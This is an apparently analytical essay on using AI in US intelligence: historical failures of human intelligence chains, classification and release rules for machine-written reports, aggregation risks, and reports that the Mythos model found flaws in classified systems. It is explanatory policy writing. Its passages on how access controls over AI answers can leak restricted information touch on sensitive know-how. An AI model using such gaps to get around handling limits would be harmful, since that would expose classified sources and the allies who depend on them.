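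Some of the changes that increased speed have also weakened oversight. The Pentagon's AI office used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defence and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, the department had set it up to be "empowered". It now reports to the chief technology officer. One of its leaders, Andrew Mapes, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets the office work much faster. Officials told the GAO that the same reorganisation was why they had not filled the empty posts in responsible AI.

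Competition with China adds to the pressure to adopt AI quickly. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security and gave agencies 120 days to update how they buy advanced models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The Pentagon has arranged for at least eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks, partly to support decisions in combat, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Many officials still think progress is too slow, and AFCEA quoted one from the AI office who called it "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go".

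China could also gain from the checks. A repository of AI failures would show an adversary which camouflage works and which kinds of false message a model fails to detect, so it would be a prime target for spies. This is a good reason to classify the details and limit who can read them. But the military still needs a record of the failures, because without one an adversary may discover the weaknesses by experiment while American commanders remain unaware of them.

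Secrecy makes outside inspection difficult in other ways. An inspector often cannot tell whether a finding was right without seeing the intercepts and images behind it, and each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. Cleared staff at the GAO, the inspectors general and the congressional committees can reduce the problem if the department gives them the material. In July, a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) still requested the complete and unredacted Minab investigation, about three months after the investigators reportedly submitted it.

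Outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon held it back for sound reasons, such as protecting its methods of choosing targets, or to avoid embarrassment. Advocates could ask for a compromise in which cleared inspectors see everything and the public receives only basic figures, such as how many systems the inspectors tested, how many failed and how many remain in use. An adversary would learn little from those figures, but the public would have to trust the inspectors, which makes their independence from the department more important.

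## How human intelligence chains have failed

Supporters of direct delivery and defenders of the named analyst disagree about how well people supply intelligence without AI. The best public evidence comes from official inquiries and declassified histories, because they show who knew what at each step. But governments open inquiries after disasters and rarely after a correct report, so these records show how human chains fail but don't provide an error rate to compare with a model's.

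### Curveball, a source nobody had checked

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed them about a decade earlier. The agencies had relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories that did not exist. The WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, traced the error through the agencies in its 2005 *Case Study* on Iraq.

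The Americans never had proper access to Curveball before the war. A foreign intelligence service controlled him, and the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* identifies it as Germany's. The Germans questioned him but kept the Americans away, saying he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. They passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose espionage branch sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Officials there told the commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging the source was the analysts' job. The analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and decided that it was, but this left nobody to establish whether he had ever worked where he said.

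Meanwhile the assessments became more certain. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had made biological agents, but said they could not confirm it. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three such agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq could make them in mobile units. Most of the new evidence in those two years consisted of further reports from the same source.

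The October 2002 estimate cited multiple sources for its claim about mobile laboratories, but all except the main source had supplied only one report each. One of these lesser sources retracted his story a year later. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The commission found a similar problem in the President's Daily Brief, where a series of items on one subject seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from a single source, which is called circular reporting.

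### Where the doubts stopped

Several people did have doubts. An American officer who met Curveball in May 2000 to test him for exposure to a biological agent noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path his mobile laboratories were supposed to take. American analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting but found some of his behaviour typical of fabricators.

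The most serious warning came that autumn, when the head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans had lunch with their representative and asked for access to Curveball. By the division head's account, the representative answered that Curveball was "crazy" and perhaps a fabricator, and that his service would deny this if asked officially. The division head said he told three offices but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources.

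On 19 December, one of his subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master of the case" and played down the objections in his written summary.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. The division head said he warned Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, and later warned Tenet himself the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council in February 2003. McLaughlin did not remember a warning, and Tenet said the subject never came up. The commission was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin, but it observed that the criticism became milder in writing and as it moved up the agency.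 It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts, though he had spent days trying to remove weak claims from his speech. The commission did not interview Curveball or the Germans, who later told the Los Angeles Times that they had made clear they could not verify his story.

CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency recalled his reports that May. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed a deadly accident there in 1998.

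Questioning the source in person would have been the most important safeguard, and only a human could have done it. But the analysts whose advice reached Powell had never met him either, so relying on human advisers did not guarantee that it would happen. The lunch is a better argument for using people, because the German would give his opinion only in private, and a system that searched the official files beforehand would not have found it. Yet the officials who heard his opinion then failed to get it to the person who needed it.

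Software could have done other parts of the work better, such as showing that nearly all the reports on mobile laboratories came from one man, or attaching the fabrication warning to every copy of the false report. The commission complained that the agencies had no electronic means of tracing which finished reports relied on which sources. The analytic standards written after Iraq require better sourcing, but someone still has to record correctly where each claim came from.

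The agencies also failed to make a much easier check. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. State Department analysts soon warned that the papers might be false, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence, apart from some aluminium tubes, suggested that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. CIA analysts cited the attempts to buy uranium and did not mention the doubts. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, an error that a computer can detect instantly if it has the document.

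### Dissent and the British review

Two CIA analysts also lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability, according to a passage late in the commission's report that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted. One had reported serious doubts from Iraq in 2003. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the prewar assessments. That finding is consistent with the analysts' treatment, because managers can punish dissent to protect an agency's reputation without any order from a politician.

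An AI system has no job to lose, so it could keep repeating an objection after a person would have given up. But it wouldn't identify the objection as important, and its users could stop querying it.

Britain made similar mistakes. Lord Butler's 2004 review found "over-reliance" on doubtful human sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). Symons (2004), then a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the review had found a foreign service's reporting on Iraqi biological agents "seriously flawed". Part of the flaw arose as the information passed between services. The review concluded that the source's account, correctly reported, would not have supported the judgement that Iraq had recently made stocks of these agents. With direct access to the source, the British could have discovered this.

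According to *Britain's Spy Machinery*, an article in the CIA's journal, the officers responsible for checking sources could not keep up because of budget cuts in the 1990s and urgent demands for assessments of Iraq's weapons. Secrecy made matters worse in one case, because officials withheld a sensitive report from the few technical experts able to judge it. The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew the report in July 2003, after the invasion.

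### The Pentagon office that briefed around the agencies

Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon policy office under Douglas Feith produced its own assessments of Iraq's relationship with al-Qaeda and presented them to senior officials, although its job was policy, not intelligence. Burns reports in *Pentagon investigation finds some prewar intelligence work inappropriate but legal* that the office's officials insisted in White House briefings that the relationship was clear, although the intelligence agencies did not support that conclusion.

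Senators Pat Roberts and Carl Levin asked for an investigation in September 2005, and the DoD Inspector General's *Report on Review of the Pre-Iraqi War Activities* (2007) appeared almost four years after the invasion. The acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, found that the office's work was neither illegal nor unauthorised but that some of it was "inappropriate". The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon office's misleading intelligence* quotes his more specific criticism that the assessments "did not clearly show the variance" with the intelligence agencies' consensus. The Pentagon's own news service led with the legal finding in DVIDS's *IG Report* (2007), calling it the third determination that the office had acted lawfully.

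Eric Edelman, who succeeded Feith, rejected even the milder criticism. He replied that the work was appropriate and that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, had directed it (Washington Times, 2007). Leaders have good reason to ask for a second opinion. The agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons, and a sceptical outsider who asked how many sources they had might have done the country a great service.

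A reader could not easily see that this second opinion was a minority view. Powell's aides or the president's could have asked the CIA why it disagreed, but only if they knew that it did. Any clerk could have warned them, without exercising judgement, by putting the agencies' conclusion on the first page. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a leader its own assessment could always display the agencies' latest one beside it, with the differences marked.

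The display would be less effective if the leader had gone to the chatbot to avoid the agencies. Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz knew they were asking for work from outside the normal chain. The remaining safeguard is then a second agency that learns of the advice and is willing to object. If the conversation is private, no agency will learn of it in time. Even the policy office's work, which left briefing papers and witnesses, stayed mostly secret until the Pentagon declassified much of the inspector general's report in April 2007 (Aftergood, 2007, *IG Report on DoD Intel Office Declassified*).

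### The Gulf of Tonkin intercepts

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin in daylight. According to an NSA history, American stations intercepted related messages before and after the attack. Two nights later, the Americans reported a second attack. President Lyndon Johnson used the reported attack to ask Congress for the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave him a free hand to widen the war in Vietnam. Another NSA history attributes his decision mainly to signals intelligence.

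The reports of a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin on 4 August were wrong. Hanyok reviewed the signals evidence for the NSA's classified journal in 2001, in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. He concluded that the attack never happened and that the NSA had presented its intelligence in a way that denied Johnson's officials the complete story. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* says he charged analysts with making the intercepts "fit the claim" of an attack. The History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* quotes him as saying that intelligence officers "deliberately skewed" the evidence.

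Louis Giles, the NSA's policy director, disputed part of this. In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), he acknowledged that Hanyok had made an even more convincing case than earlier historians that the second attack did not happen, but he objected to other statements in the study. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Their dispute over how the agency treated its evidence matters for judging the people involved, but it matters less for the safeguard. Johnson's officials needed to see the intercepts that did not fit the claim of a second attack, whether analysts had hidden them or honestly thought them irrelevant.

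A second agency with all the raw intercepts might have noticed the gaps. That check doesn't require a human reader and may be a good use for AI. A model could compare a finished report with every intercept from the same hours and list those the report leaves out. But it could also repeat the error if an official, with the real attack of 2 August in mind, asked it only for "evidence of the second attack".

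The correction came far too late to affect the war. Hanyok could make it only because the NSA had kept the original intercepts for 37 years. The public could not read his work until late 2005. The National Security Archive cites reporting by Scott Shane of the New York Times that senior NSA officials feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence on Iraq.

### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine occurred on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. His computers analysed satellite data for signs of American missile launches and were meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to respond (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). They reported one launch and then four more. Tension was already high because the Soviet military had shot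 down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*).

The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), said that Petrov's protocols required him to report the attack up the chain of command. Petrov instead judged it a false alarm because, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), and engineers later changed the software to filter out such reports.

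People cite Petrov as a reason to keep humans between machines and leaders, and he deserves the credit he gets. But nobody knows whether a war would have started if he had reported an attack. He could not launch missiles himself, and the commanders above him might also have waited for radar confirmation.

Petrov's reasoning also resembles that of the analysts who believed Curveball. He dismissed the satellite's warning partly because it did not match the attack he expected, just as they dismissed the wall because it did not match the weapons programme they expected. His assumption about how a war would begin happened to be right, but it would have misled him if the United States had launched only five missiles.

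The radar made Petrov's doubt safer to act on, because it worked on a different principle from the satellites and would have detected real missiles within minutes. An automated system can compare the two sources, and designers could have required them to agree before any alarm went out. Petrov added a suspicion that the designers had not written into the procedure, and he was willing to break the procedure because of it. An AI adviser might notice that five missiles were an odd way to start a war. It is much harder to decide whether it should have authority to suppress the warning, since it could also suppress a real one.

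### Retractions and broken cooperation in 2026

The American chain has not become reliably better since Iraq, whichever side is right about the 19 intelligence products that the CIA withdrew in February 2026. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had flagged all 19, and *CIA rescinds 19 DEI-infused intel reports* (Christenson, 2026) reports that the agency fully retracted 17 and withdrew two for revision.

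The CIA published redacted versions of only three of the retracted reports. They concerned women in violent white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. Lyngaas (2026) pointed out in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that the agency had issued them under three different presidents. He also quoted Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who welcomed the retractions and said he had been sending such reports back for years because "they contain no intelligence".

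Senator Warner objected in a statement, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), that intelligence professionals should make such judgements, not a politically appointed board. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) defended the report on extremist women in detail, arguing that later events had supported its findings. He cited Dallas Humber, an American sentenced in 2025 to 30 years in prison for crimes that included soliciting the murder of federal officials. He also noted that the board's members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman known for disputing intelligence findings on Russian election interference.

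Cotton and Stabile were partly answering different questions. A report can be accurate and still be a poor use of a spy agency, particularly if it draws mainly on public sources, as Stabile says this one does. But the CIA's stated reason was bias, and Stabile wrote that former officials who reviewed the published texts found no sign of bias. Outsiders cannot judge the other 16 reports. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* warns that the retractions may teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable, a harm that would occur even if some of the reports deserved to be retracted.

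Cooperation between agencies has also suffered. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) cites eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, who said that sharing on Iran and other threats had slowed and in some cases stopped for a time. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines all the agencies' views for decision-makers. One official said the CIA had recently resumed co-writing some of them.

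*US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, NDTV's version of the same Reuters story, includes two claims directly relevant to the safeguards in the older cases. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. Three said some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House because they fear retaliation. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's work, and an official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said the number of assessments was close to its historical trend. Both statements could be true even if none of the assessments focused on the war in Iran.

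If the officials are right, a leader who relies on the human chain today may be getting less dissent and less checking by a second agency than the formal procedures call for. AI would not necessarily restore either. According to the story, the FBI also withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks during a dispute over authority. A search tool at the centre could not have found what the FBI had not sent.

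### Where the comparison with AI stops

Curveball resembles a chatbot that makes things up, since both give detailed, plausible accounts that readers want to believe. Both can also be questioned again, but in different ways. Officers can compare an informant's new answers with where he was and whom he knew. Testers can put the same question to a model a thousand times with different documents, which no interrogator could do to Curveball. To check where a claim came from, someone still has to go back to the documents, as officials eventually did with the report on the Chinese ship.

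An informant also has motives. The CIA concluded that Curveball probably lied to win permanent asylum, and the officer who argued against him in December 2002 had noticed that he became less helpful once he had the equivalent of a green card. Intelligence officers know to look for such signs. A model has no such motive for misreading a cargo list, so its mistakes will not reflect anyone's interests in this way. They may instead come from a blurred image, an unusual abbreviation or the wording of the question, and an officer who is good at spotting liars may be no better than anyone else at spotting these mistakes. If an enemy has planted a lie in the documents, the usual questions about motive still apply to that enemy.

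Scale is another difference. Curveball's reports came out about once a week, through one branch of one agency. A model that several agencies use could put the same mistake into hundreds of reports in a day, under the names of different offices. Analysts could in principle trace every Curveball report to one man, but they would find it harder to recognise a shared error in reports that seemed to come from separate teams with their own sources.

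Central records could make such an error easier to correct. If every report recorded the model version and the passages it drew on, an agency could list all the affected reports within hours. But people would still have to decide to withdraw them. Most CIA analysts had stopped believing Curveball by January 2004, and the agency did not recall his reports until May. Analysts told the commission that managers were slow to change their position because they worried about how it would look to the agency's leaders and the rest of the government. Officials who had championed an AI system would have the same reason to wait.

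## Who may classify, release and brief what an AI finds

The CIA could recall Curveball's reports because American agencies had formally issued them. When software writes a report, it is less clear who issued it. The main American rules on classifying, sharing and briefing intelligence predate chatbots and assume that a person does each job, so agencies have to work out how to apply them to software.

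### Who classifies text that a machine wrote

Executive Order 13526, which still governs American classification, sets four conditions for classifying new information. An official with original classification authority must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.

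An AI system cannot hold original classification authority, which is the authority to classify information for the first time. The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials the president designates hold it and can delegate it in writing to other government officials. These officials must complete classification training every year or lose the authority until they do. An AI system can suggest a level such as Top Secret, but one of these officials has to make the decision.

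Most intelligence reports don't need an original classification decision, because they restate information that someone has already classified. Summarising such information is derivative classification. The writer must carry the old markings forward, list the sources, and give a name or identifier. *Identification and Markings*, part of the federal regulations in the eCFR, gives the example "Classified By: Peggy Jones, Lead Analyst". A similar rule in the eCFR applies to contractors' employees, so an agency cannot avoid the requirement by having a company run the model.

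Since language models mostly summarise, AI text would usually fall under derivative classification. If an analyst drafts a report with a model, checks the markings and signs it, the rules apply as usual. They are harder to apply when a machine generates the report and no person marks it. An agency could print the identification number of the official who runs the system, but that official would be vouching for markings on reports they had never read. The 2009 order does not address this arrangement.

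Classification guides are a better solution. A guide lists decisions about what to classify and at what level, and a senior official must approve it personally and in writing. If a guide classifies as Top Secret anything that reveals American access to a certain navy's radio link, software can apply that decision, which a person has already made, to each new report about the invented freighter.

This stops working when the model finds something that no guide covers. Suppose it detects that the naval officer always radios the port two days before a weapons shipment. An employee who discovers this and thinks it needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. That procedure depends on a person believing that the information is sensitive, which cannot happen if software sends the finding out before anyone has read it.

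Readers can also misunderstand the "Classified By" line. The person named there vouches for the marking and may know nothing about whether the report is true. A machine-generated report could therefore carry a person's name, in full compliance with the order, even though nobody is accountable for its conclusions.

### Marking a chatbot's answer

The regulations already cover pages that a computer assembles in response to a query. If the system can determine the correct marking, it must display that marking. Otherwise the page should take the highest classification in the database and carry a warning, and nobody may use the page as a source for derivative classification.

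The regulations do not mention chatbots, but an answer drawn from secret files closely fits this description. Applying the rule could also help catch errors, because an analyst who wanted to reuse an unmarked answer would have to go back to the original documents for the markings and might then notice that the manifest lists pumps. Nobody has said publicly whether the chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship marked its answer.

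ODNI's AI directive also requires each agency to decide whether an AI system has "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate classified data" it has been exposed to. If it does, its output takes the highest classification and the most restrictive markings of all that data, unless classification guidance supports something else. If it doesn't, staff mark the output as they would if no AI had been involved.

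Much depends on what "exposed" means. Training changes a model's internal values, so a model trained on Top Secret agent reports could repeat part of one in any answer. A model that only receives documents along with a question does not normally retain them after the session, although the software around it may keep a log. If an agency treated both models the same way, a summary of a public weather forecast could become Top Secret, and a ship's captain might not be allowed to read it. The directive's default is the higher level, whereas the executive order favours the lower one when there is significant doubt.

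The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, issued guidance on AI on 30 March 2026 (ISOO, 2026). The notice confirms that the executive order applies to AI systems. It prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into any system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to networks not accredited for such material. It does not specify whose name should go on text written by AI.

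### When public facts become secret together

Facts that are harmless on their own can be sensitive when combined. For example, a shipping record might show a tanker off Oman, an online photograph might show fighters on a runway, and a flight tracker might show refuelling aircraft leaving the same base every night. Together, these facts might reveal when and where an attack will begin.

The executive order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards. An original classification authority has to make that determination. Every paragraph of a report based on such a compilation can be marked "(U)", for unclassified, while the report as a whole is Secret. The report must explain when its parts become classified together.

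AI makes compilation easy. A hundred public facts form 4,950 pairs, and a model can quickly look for a connection in each. No official could rule on every connection it finds. An agency could use a classification guide to list sensitive combinations, such as an aircraft carrier's position and its refuelling schedule, and have software hold back any answer that contains one. But the list would not include combinations that nobody had thought of.

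Chinese companies already sell this kind of work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* describes two from Hangzhou, MizarVision and Jing'an Technology. MizarVision uses AI to combine Western and Chinese data, apparently including satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft send to report their positions. Images credited to the company showed the American build-up before the war with Iran, including two carrier groups in transit and the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Jing'an said it had tracked more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military-related movements. It also released, and later deleted, what it claimed was a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers.

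American officials and intelligence experts disagree about how serious this threat is. The companies could plausibly count aircraft in satellite images, and others can check the count against the same images. Listening to stealth bombers would require intercepting protected communications rather than compiling public data. American officials and former analysts doubted that the companies could do it. A person in China's private defence industry said MizarVision had no real-time access to American imaging sources.

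Analysts also pointed out that the capture of Nicolás Maduro had surprised Beijing, although MizarVision says it tracked the American escalation "months in advance". Both could be true, because a company can count ships correctly without knowing how a president plans to use them, or the company may be exaggerating. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that Chinese intelligence was under pressure after the Maduro operation and that publicity from such companies was one way to respond.

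American classification rules cannot stop any of this, because they cover only information that the United States government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. An NGA analyst who used a model to recreate MizarVision's map might have to mark the result Secret even while the company's version remained on social media. The marking would still serve a purpose, because the American version could show which of MizarVision's claims were right, which is information China would want.

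### Who may pass a report on

The executive order leaves the procedures for releasing finished intelligence to agency heads and does not name one official to release it. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists separate rules for sharing with foreign governments, with readers in the executive branch and among the agencies. An agency that holds another agency's classified report may normally give it to a third American agency without asking the agency that produced it, but each reader still has to meet the order's usual conditions for access. A briefer who describes the report aloud has to respect the same limits.

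Under originator control, the agency that produced a report can restrict this sharing by marking the report to show that others need its permission first. Officials may pass American intelligence to a foreign government only if the law or the rules under the order allow it, the president directs it, or the originator consents.

In an emergency, an agency head or a designee may disclose classified information, including originator-controlled information, to people who would not normally qualify to receive it, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The official must disclose as little as possible and promptly tell the originator.

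An automatic alert might be useful in such an emergency, for instance to warn an uncleared captain that a missile launcher has his ship in range. But the order leaves the decision to an official, so an agency that wanted software to send the warning within seconds would need one to approve that type of alert in advance. It is debatable whether this would count as authorising disclosure "in an emergency", since the official would not yet know what the emergency was.

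The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information causes damage, and American agencies must give that information at least the protection the supplying government requires. A British assessment can keep its British marking or receive an American one that gives at least equivalent protection. Under the regulations, American documents containing allied information should normally name the country it came from.

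### Can a search tool respect those limits?

Suppose a White House aide asks an AI system about a freighter, and its search finds a public shipping record, an NSA report, an originator-controlled CIA report and a British assessment. Software can compare each document's markings with the aide's permissions and withhold the CIA report. Databases have long done this, and software will probably apply these limits more consistently than tired staff.

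The model's answer is harder to control than its search. If half a sentence draws on the British assessment, that half-sentence must carry the British restriction, and the aide needs to see the restriction before forwarding the answer. ODNI's AI directive says AI must be designed to comply with handling requirements and to carry them forward "as appropriate and feasible". It also requires agencies to keep inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable". Those qualifications may be realistic, but they would let an agency use a tool that sometimes loses an ally's restriction.

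Country markings may also be missing on purpose. If the United States must conceal that a document contains foreign information, the regulations require staff to mark it as if it were entirely American. A search tool that identifies allied documents by their country markings would miss that document. The ally would then depend on some other restriction, such as originator control, or on an officer who knows where the information came from.

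Training a model on the CIA report creates a more lasting problem, because the model could reveal the report's contents to the aide even if the search withholds the report itself. An agency could keep restricted documents out of training or build a separate model for each group of readers, but both options would make the system less useful.

Even a correct refusal can reveal classified information. If an aide asks whether an agent has reported on a freighter and the system replies that access is denied, the aide learns that a report probably exists. Engineers can have the system reply as if it had found nothing, but then the aide doesn't know that important evidence is missing. A duty officer could call the CIA, which originated the report, and ask it to make an exception. A well-designed system could send the same request without telling the aide, as long as somebody at the CIA was there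 to answer it.

### Which AI rules are in force

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024 (White House, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). An accompanying framework limited how agencies could use AI. Agencies could issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output only with a warning clear enough for readers to recognise them as such. The NGA's machine-generated label serves much the same purpose.

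President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights.

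NSPM-11 does not require a warning on reports based solely on AI output. It requires AI systems to be reliable and tested. It also keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. A false report about a ship's cargo would not breach any of those obligations.

NSPM-11 called for a new, more detailed policy on governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex, within 90 days, or by 3 September. It is not clear from public sources whether officials met the deadline.

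For now, readers' right to know about AI's role rests mainly on ODNI's AI directive, which requires a notice that can be as simple as a watermark. The directive has its own basis in law, and PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* summarises a statute that separately requires the Director of National Intelligence to set AI policies. But the directive required agencies to base their risk rules on NSM-25 and its framework, both of which the president has since withdrawn. Under NSPM-11, agencies must update their policies once the new guidance is out, which suggests that the directive remains in force until then. In July, the community's website still listed the 2024 framework on its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* page.

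| Rule | Main requirement for AI-produced intelligence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526, 2009 | A person who classifies derivatively must "be identified by name and position, or by personal identifier" | In force |
| NSM-25 and its framework, October 2024 | A clear warning on reports based solely on AI output | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| ODNI's AI directive, January 2025 | Recipients "shall be informed" of AI's role, with exceptions | Apparently in force, but partly based on NSM-25 |
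| ISOO's notice, March 2026 | No classified information in unaccredited or internet-connected AI systems | In force |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" | In force, with detailed policy to follow |

The directive does not cover Special Operations Command, where the false report on the Chinese ship began, because the command is not part of the intelligence community. It also largely exempts free public AI tools that staff use without modification and on the same terms as everyone else. Pentagon rules and the executive order still apply to the command, but neither the order nor NSPM-11 would have required a notice that a chatbot had supplied the claim about the cargo.

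### What Mythos found in classified systems

In 2026 American intelligence agencies tested Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that can find software flaws, on highly secure government computer systems. The tests took place through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative that brought companies together to secure the world's critical software. An unnamed American official described the tests to the Associated Press on 23 June, in a story carried by NDTV, and said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

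A finding like this qualifies for classification because vulnerabilities in national security systems are among the eight categories in the executive order. Mythos could not classify its own list of flaws, so one of the testers would normally have marked it by following a classification guide, or sent it to an official with original classification authority if no guide applied. No public account identifies who did this. The agencies that ran the affected systems would have needed the results, and so would the NSA. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the NSA director's role as "National Manager" for the security of national security systems across the government.

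Senator Mark Warner says General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, then told him about the tests. Warner was an obvious person to tell because he is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The executive order allows authorised officials to share classified information outside the executive branch if they ensure it gets equivalent protection there.

Warner made the finding public at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and attributed the claim to Rudd. It is not publicly known whether anyone had cleared the statement for release. If it was classified, Warner's saying it in public did not automatically declassify it, and officials with clearances were still not free to discuss it. This may be why the NSA declined to comment.

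Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before their release, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The Economist quoted him accurately on 14 June, but social media users then dropped the context. Two news articles changed other details. Warner had spoken of "our" classified systems, but Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, wrote that the systems belonged to the NSA and presented his words as a quotation from Rudd. Security Affairs, in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, placed his remark at an intelligence committee hearing.

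"Identified vulnerabilities" and "broke into" describe different results. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as a program that accepts a password it should reject. To break in, an attacker also has to reach the system, turn the weakness into a working attack and get past any other defences. A model that reads a program's source code could find many vulnerabilities without accessing the computers that run it.

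The two accounts may not fully contradict each other. The official said only that finding the flaws within hours didn't imply exploiting them that fast, which leaves open whether Mythos did exploit them. Rudd may have been describing a later stage of the tests, or Warner may have simplified what he heard. The official's reference to "certain" vulnerabilities also doesn't show how many systems had them. Each version reached the public through one person, and neither Rudd nor the NSA is known to have confirmed either version.

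The difference would affect how a leader responds. If Mythos had broken into almost every classified system within hours, the leader would have a strong case for disconnecting some of them that night. If it had found flaws that nobody had yet exploited, engineers might have time to repair them, starting with the most dangerous. A careful briefer would say which systems the testers examined, what access they gave the model, whether it got in and who confirmed the result. The public has none of this information, and much of it should probably stay secret because it would help an attacker.

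Any exaggeration of what Mythos found happened as people passed it on, so labeling the original report as AI-produced would not have prevented it. Warner's listeners needed the exact wording of the test result, but the classification rules made it difficult for anyone with access to that wording to correct him in public.

### Keeping a leader's chatbot exchanges

If a leader acts on a chatbot's answer, investigators may later need to see that answer. American law distinguishes between agencies' records and a president's. According to FedScoop, the National Archives advises agencies to keep AI exchanges as records if they rely on them to make decisions, use them in official business or incorporate them into an agency system. Each agency decides when a use goes beyond personal convenience. An admiral's exchange with a chatbot about whether to board a freighter is probably worth keeping, but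 a request to shorten an email probably isn't.

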